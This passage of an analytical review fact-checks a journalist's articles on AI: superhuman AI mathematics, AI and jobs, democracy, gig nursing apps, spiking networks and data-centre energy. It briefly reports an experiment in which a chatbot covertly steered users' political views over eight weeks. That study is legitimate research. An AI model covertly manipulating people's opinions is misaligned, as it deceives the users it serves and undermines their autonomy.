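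Mols adds his own caution by calling this "a possible path". Arora's wording, at least, also became more careful. The abstract for his Harvard lecture, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* (Arora, 2026), refers to AI self-improvement as a hypothesis. Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* mentions one of the obstacles, "cognitive wells", where a model settles on a line of reasoning and has trouble leaving it. Arora's group had a new method that sometimes got models out, at a cost of $20 to $30 per problem.

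### Three details in the article

Mols dates AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for geometry problems, to 2023. Trinh and Luong (2024) announced it in *AlphaGeometry* on 17 January 2024, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The program had solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9.

The article also credits Morph Labs with Gauss, an AI agent that translates proofs into Lean, but Math, Inc. developed it. Math, Inc. used Gauss to produce about 25,000 lines of Lean for a strong form of the prime number theorem, a result about how often prime numbers occur. The error is understandable, since AI Engineer's *Jesse Han* describes Han as both founder of Morph Labs and chief executive of Math, Inc.

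The article's most important claim is that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved five of six Olympiad problems. That would be surprising for a model that solved only 13% of PutnamBench, and the result isn't in the abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper, which lists the model's best results. OpenAI's and Google's models each solved five of six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, so the article may have mistakenly attributed their result to Arora's model. The figure could also come from a later run of Goedel-Prover.

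Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators graded its model's answers by the same criteria as the students'. The result shows that AI had become very good at competition mathematics, but it is weaker evidence for Arora's argument about a loop in which Lean grades the answers.

### What the other speakers said

Arora discussed AI again on a panel the next day. The other three members, Yang-Hui He, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Maia Fraser, appear in the Physics World report *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025), but not in Mols's article. Gómez-Serrano largely supported Arora, saying that AI was producing results in a day or two that would have taken a mathematician months. He, a mathematical physicist and AI enthusiast, marvelled that AI did mathematics so well without understanding any, and asked, "Where is our place?" Fraser worried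 that changes would happen by default, before anyone had considered whether people wanted them.

Harris mistakenly writes that Arora is developing Lean, an error Mols avoids. Arora works on Goedel-Prover, which writes proofs for Lean to check. But Harris gives readers a much better idea of how mathematicians felt about the lecture. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?* adds that many of the young researchers wondered over coffee whether they would still have jobs in five to ten years.

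The panel also disagreed about whether AI can find its own questions, the last step of Arora's loop. Arora guessed that AI would be good at making conjectures. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues had devised a strict test of this, called the Birch test. An AI passes if, without human influence, it arrives at a conjecture that people can interpret and find interesting enough to work on. Yang-Hui He said that nothing in hundreds of papers over the past decade had passed. His own group had used machine learning to find a striking pattern in elliptic curves, a much-studied kind of equation, but the pattern failed the test because people had chosen the algorithm.

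A discovery the following month shows how hard it can be to separate the machine's part from the human one. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how five mathematicians, with help from DeepMind, asked its program AlphaEvolve for a particular structure in the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code. One of the mathematicians noticed that the code became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of two, which led them to recognize that AlphaEvolve had found enormous, many-dimensional cubes that nobody had asked for.

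### Did the forecast come true?

Mols quotes Arora's prediction that AI would "very soon" rewrite proofs in Lean, which it was already starting to do. Lichtman and Han presented their prime number proof at MIT in the same month as Arora's lecture (*Gauss*, 2025), though Math, Inc. says that people had guided its agent, Gauss. For a later proof about the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, the company gave Gauss only the paper, and it produced around 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the proof was in Lean a day later.

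AI made discoveries faster than most mathematicians expected. In Quanta Magazine's April 2026 article, Terence Tao compared AI models to little jumping robots that were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". Five months later, Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Collins's word "individualistic" doesn't describe such a large team well.

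In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result is in computational complexity, the field Arora is known for, and concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently even for large tables. The proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

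The same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of an AI model. The news list on AIhub's *AAAI2026 invited talk machine learning for particle physics* (2026) includes an article that calls the result "a proof no human can read".

Whether these results make AI superhuman depends on how one reads Arora's definition. In Mols's version, the test is the number of theorems proved, which is too easy to pass. To train AlphaGeometry, its developers generated a billion random diagrams, had a program work out what followed from them, and kept 100 million different examples. Few of these would interest a mathematician, but they came with proofs, so machines had probably proved more theorems than people had before Arora gave his lecture.

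Skuse quotes Arora as saying "strictly more than the set of theorems humans have proven". A mathematician could take this to mean that the AI must be able to prove every theorem people have proved, plus at least one more. AlphaGeometry fails this test because it only does geometry. The results of 2026 supply the additional theorems, but 722 manuscripts can't show that a model could have found every human proof. That would also be hard to test, because a model that has read those proofs may just repeat them.

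A more useful standard is whether AI can prove important theorems that people have tried and failed to prove. It clearly can, and the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months after Arora's lecture. Skuse's report had suggested that a superhuman AI mathematician was five to ten years away.

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. This is a good reason not to measure progress by Arora's definition, which an AI could meet without anyone learning much, but it doesn't contradict his forecast.

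One of Alpöge's earlier results shows the difference. In August 2026, he used Anthropic's model Claude to show that complex numbers can consistently describe a six-dimensional sphere, which settled a question from 1947. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that the paper of nearly 100 pages was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". A researcher at OpenAI then produced a formal proof of a version of the statement, which made mathematicians confident that it was true, but Abouzaid said the work of understanding Alpöge's argument had only just begun. By then, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois had written a note to explain the argument more clearly.

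## How do his articles treat AI's effects on society and the climate?

Mols began with his own profession in *How Computation is Changing Journalism* (2019). In the article, Nicholas Diakopoulos expects journalists to keep their jobs, partly because AI also creates work, such as maintaining data feeds, editing templates and checking results. His best example of what AI can add is the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*'s investigation of doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct. A machine learning program picked out the most promising of 100,000 documents, which would have taken reporters thousands of hours to read. The newspaper found more than 2,400 such doctors, about half of whom still had licences.

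In that case, AI helped produce a story that nobody would otherwise have written. But language models can now also write many routine articles. Even if journalists' jobs only change, a newsroom may need fewer people to do them.

Marleen Huysman's group of 35 at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam has studied such changes from inside organisations, joining their daily routine for months or even years to observe what employees do with a new AI system. In *The Impact of AI on Organizations* (2020), she tells Mols that the gap between developers and users was much bigger than the group had expected. Dutch police officers, for example, found a crime-prediction system too difficult to interpret, so the force set up an intelligence unit to translate the system's output into instructions. A multinational introduced a hiring algorithm to support its personnel staff, but the algorithm ended up selecting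 the candidates while the staff fed it data and corrected its mistakes. This is the kind of new work Diakopoulos predicted, but the staff had lost the most interesting part of their job.

Another company fired most of its salespeople because a fairly simple program was, in theory, better at predicting when to contact a client. The program did much worse than they had. The salespeople had known their clients personally and asked about their families, and nobody had realised how much this mattered. Huysman's method is good at finding such surprises, but it covers too few organisations to show how common they are.

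In her 2020 examples, she also assumes that managers decide when to introduce AI. But in Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *AI is not just a hype*, she says that generative AI is "finding its own way into the workplace" as employees adopt it for all kinds of tasks. This brings a different risk, which Huysman raised in a 2025 lecture when she asked whether people who consult a chatbot instead of their colleagues would turn organisations into collections of "one-man bands".

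Studies from 2026 mostly support the idea that AI changes more jobs than it removes, except perhaps for beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Neither Diakopoulos nor Huysman discusses beginners with Mols. Huysman's method of following employees around would tend to miss them, because it excludes applicants who weren't hired.

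### The 2025 report on AI risks

In *AI Risks for Democracy, the Economy, and Civil Rights* (2025), Mols complains that talk of an AI race has pushed aside the debate about how AI can benefit society. He dates this to the launch of DeepSeek R1, "the Chinese open-source variant of OpenAI's GPT-o1". That description is wrong, and it makes a competitor look like a copy. DeepSeek built R1 on its own model, V3, and OpenAI had never released its model, which was called o1 rather than GPT-o1, for others to modify. OpenAI did suspect DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, but that wouldn't make R1 a variant of o1.

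The rest of the article covers three speakers at the Boston AAAS meeting. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, showed that civil liberties, elections and the functioning of government had declined worldwide over ten years. She argued that AI makes democracies less stable when it amplifies false information. Recommendation algorithms affect markets, politics and social norms, which then affect the algorithms. Chatbots add to the problem because people treat them as experts, although a language model returns what is "both probable and likable", which may not be true. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain most of the decline, though recommendation algorithms may have contributed.

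Later experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds, at least when they argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

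These results cast doubt on Eliassi-Rad's remedy. She thought regulation would not be enough and that "the real safeguard is education" about how generative AI works. But the chatbot had the most effect when it was open about what it was doing, so understanding the technology may not offer much protection. Neither experiment tested her other worry, that people can no longer tell whether a video or a voice is real.

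Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, argued that automation since 1980 has raised productivity disappointingly little, while about half of Americans have seen little improvement in their wages. Both can easily happen at once. If a machine does for $19 what a worker did for $20, the company will replace the worker, but the economy gains only a dollar. A machine that helps the worker do something new can raise both output and wages. Acemoglu wants developers to aim for such "machine usefulness" instead of "machine intelligence", his term for pursuing machines that replace human thinking. He doesn't expect the free market to make this change and wants new institutions, like those that followed the Industrial Revolution.

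American figures for the third quarter of 2026 fit his account fairly well. Output per hour rose a modest 2.1% from a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and were heading for their first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause of either figure.

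Acemoglu's distinction is hard to apply to a particular product. The multinational in Huysman's study introduced its hiring algorithm to support people, but the algorithm ended up deciding for them. A program that writes software can help one programmer do more and leave another without work. The outcome depends on employers as well as developers, which strengthens Acemoglu's case for institutions but weakens his case for a different kind of AI.

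Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction author and digital rights activist, was more interested in who profits. He coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms decline. A platform treats its users well while it grows, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, and finally exploits those customers too, to keep all the value for itself.

Doctorow also doubted that AI could do people's jobs. He said that expecting it to reason as people do after training with more data and computing power was like breeding faster horses and expecting a mare to give birth to a locomotive. The comparison is less convincing after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But he added that an AI salesman can still convince your boss to replace you with a system that can't do your job. Mols had reported an example five years earlier, when Huysman told him about the company that fired its salespeople.

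### Nurses' debts and nurses' pay

Doctorow said that three apps, each advertised as "Uber for nurses", hire most of America's hospital nurses. He said the market leader, ShiftKey, can buy a nurse's credit data before offering a shift, and that it offers nurses with more credit card debt less pay for the same work.

His source was probably Wells and Spilda (2024), *Uber for Nursing*, a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. Doctorow (2024) wrote about the subject on his blog in the month the brief came out, in *Nurses whose shitty boss is a shitty app*. Wells and Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants. They write that the gig economy has "a foothold" in health care, which is far from hiring most hospital nurses. They also write that apps "may" set pay using information about a nurse, including how much debt she might have. In testimony in June 2026, Wells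 (2026) still wrote only that opaque pay "could" enable companies to use personal data in this way. Doctorow had presented this possibility as fact. *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*, published on a nursing website, did the same, crediting a Roosevelt Institute brief with finding that some platforms do pay indebted nurses less.

Other complaints have better evidence. Wells and Spilda found that nurses pay fees to bid for shifts and win them by offering to work for less than their colleagues. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project also describes this bidding and names ShiftKey as one of the companies. A nurse with debts may well bid lower because she needs the shift, and would then earn less even if the app had no data on her credit. Fortune (2026) reports that Clipboard Health, another of the companies, lobbied in Georgia for an exemption from rules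 on workers' compensation and unemployment insurance.

Mols quotes Doctorow's accusation against ShiftKey in full, without evidence or a reply from the company. He should have asked for both.

### Bohté's energy-saving networks

Mols wrote about AI's energy use in 2020, when he interviewed Sander Bohté of CWI for an article the ACM published as *Keeping It Local*. Bohté works on spiking neural networks, which imitate the short electrical pulses in the brain. In a conventional network, each neuron sends a number to other neurons at every time step. The receiving neuron multiplies that number by the strength of the connection and adds the result to its total. A spiking neuron sends a single pulse only when its total crosses a threshold. All pulses are the same size, so the receiving neuron doesn't need to multiply and only adds the strength of the connection when a pulse arrives.

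Yin, Corradi and Bohté (2020), in *Effective and Efficient Computation with Multiple-timescale Spiking Recurrent Neural Networks*, assume that a multiplication followed by an addition takes 3.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an addition alone 0.1. They studied recurrent networks, in which neurons in a layer also send signals to each other. For a layer of n neurons with m inputs, the energy per time step is:

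Conventional: (mn + n²) × 3.2

Spiking: (mn + n² + 2n) × 0.1 × F + 2n × 3.2

F is the fraction of neurons that fire at each step. The last term is the energy used to update the neurons' internal states, which still requires multiplication. With 128 inputs and 128 neurons, a tenth of which fire, the conventional layer uses about 105,000 picojoules and the spiking layer about 1,150, a 91-fold reduction.

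The researchers calculated in the same way, without measuring on a chip, that their spiking networks were 28 to 243 times as efficient as non-spiking versions of the same networks, and up to 1,900 times as efficient as some older types. They describe these gains as theoretical. In his introduction, Mols writes simply that applications can become 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient, closely following CWI's press release, *Breakthrough in energy efficient artificial intelligence*. He did ask about hardware, and Bohté replied that only experimental chips existed. Computable (2020), a Dutch trade publication, put that warning in its first paragraph.

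In October 2021, CWI reported a much smaller gain, a factor of 20, on μBrain, a real chip with 336 spiking neurons. Bohté explained that converting signals and reading data also take energy. He still considered 20 a lot, since a chip implanted to detect heart defects could run for a year on one battery. Yin, Corradi and Bohté (2021) again calculated a theoretical gain of one to three orders of magnitude in the paper behind this announcement, *Accurate and efficient time-domain classification with adaptive spiking recurrent neural networks*.

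Other researchers have since criticised the practice of counting only arithmetic. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, point out that moving data often takes more energy than computing with it, and that a spiking network may have to fetch the same connection strengths repeatedly. They compared spiking networks with conventional ones that save energy by using less precise numbers. On typical hardware, a spiking network that runs for five time steps uses less energy only if, on average, fewer than 5.7% of its neurons fire at each step. Most of Bohté's 2020 networks fired more often than that, though the threshold may not apply to them, because tasks such as following a heartbeat take many time steps anyway. *STEP* (2025) makes a similar comparison for transformers, the kind of network behind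 chatbots. The spiking version used more energy than the low-precision one once the researchers included memory access.

Bohté's networks had only about 1,000 neurons. They suited devices such as smartwatches but could not replace the large models that run in data centres, whose electricity use Mols covered in 2025.

### The climate report

*AI in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) covers another session at the Boston meeting, on whether AI will increase or decrease energy use overall. Priya Donti of MIT, who co-founded Climate Change AI, described ways AI could help. It can detect methane leaks, predict the output of wind and solar power, and speed up the search for better batteries. The German railway company Deutsche Bahn uses AI to find faults in its switches.

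Donti also warned about rebound effects, in which people use something more because it has become more efficient. If a chatbot's answers took half as much energy and people therefore asked three times as many questions, total energy use would rise by 50%. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, found that demand for computing has grown faster than hardware efficiency. People might have wanted more AI even if it had stayed inefficient, so this doesn't prove a rebound.

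Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied data centres for 20 years. He said their energy use rose rapidly until about 2010, levelled off until about 2018 as hardware and software improved, and is now rising again. Researchers can't tell exactly how fast, because companies don't disclose how many servers they have or how they cool them. Without full data, estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030, AI servers answering users' requests will work at 20% of their capacity on average, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their maximum power. If both figures are 30% instead, their estimate of data centres' electricity use that year rises by a fifth.

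Mols reports that Masanet and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected AI data centres to grow from 4.4% of US energy use in 2024 to between 6.7% and 12.0% in 2028. The percentages match those in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), but there they are shares of electricity rather than total energy, and they cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. The 4.4% is also for 2023, not 2024.

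The most misleading of these errors is attributing all data centres' electricity use to AI. Data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, but AI servers used only a little over 40 of that, or about 1% of US electricity, not counting cooling. Masanet co-wrote the report and presumably knew this, though he may have been imprecise in his talk.

Smith and colleagues most recently estimated, in June 2026, that data centres used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. AI servers would account for 55% of data centres' use in 2030, or about 6.5% of the country's electricity. Their main estimate for 2028 falls in the middle of the earlier range, so the growth Mols reported still looks likely. But other forecasts differ considerably. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, while Smith and colleagues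 expected 649.

Masanet also wanted more research on water, air pollution and the communities near data centres. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion. Most of the water is therefore used at power plants, which may be far from the data centres.

Elke Weber of Princeton said that even well-informed people don't know which of their actions would help the climate, and that they care too little about future costs. She suggested that AI could choose energy-saving default settings in a smart home, or remind people that 80% of Americans care about climate change. She thought even "a little prompt on your smartphone" might help. The eight-week chatbot experiment gives some reason to doubt that prompts would work, since repeated small arguments barely changed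 anyone's views, although a reminder is not an argument. Default settings seem more promising because they save energy without having to persuade anyone.

### Risks the articles leave out

Most of the risks in Mols's ACM articles are ones that people already faced or could easily imagine, such as job losses, inequality, discrimination, misinformation, unsafe cars, opaque decisions and energy use. None of the 20 articles is about losing control of advanced AI, where AI systems would act against people's wishes and people could not stop them. None raises the subject in its opening paragraphs, and the two reports from Boston never mention it. No article is mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons.

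The conference sessions partly explain this. The organisers of the Boston session called it "Risks from AI to the Economy and Society" and invited speakers on those subjects. Acemoglu and Doctorow both thought people expected too much of AI, so they were unlikely to warn that it might become too capable. Timing may be another reason. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning publicly about advanced AI in May 2023, just as the long gap in Mols's list of ACM articles began.

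Still, Mols chooses which sessions to cover and what to report from them, and he left out Bengio's warning about the misuse of powerful AI in 2022. He also had an obvious opportunity to discuss AI's effects on society in December 2025, when he introduced the article about Arora on his blog with the prediction that evidence of AI superintelligence would probably appear in mathematics first. Readers might well have wondered where it would appear next, but the article opens with how many theorems such a machine could prove.
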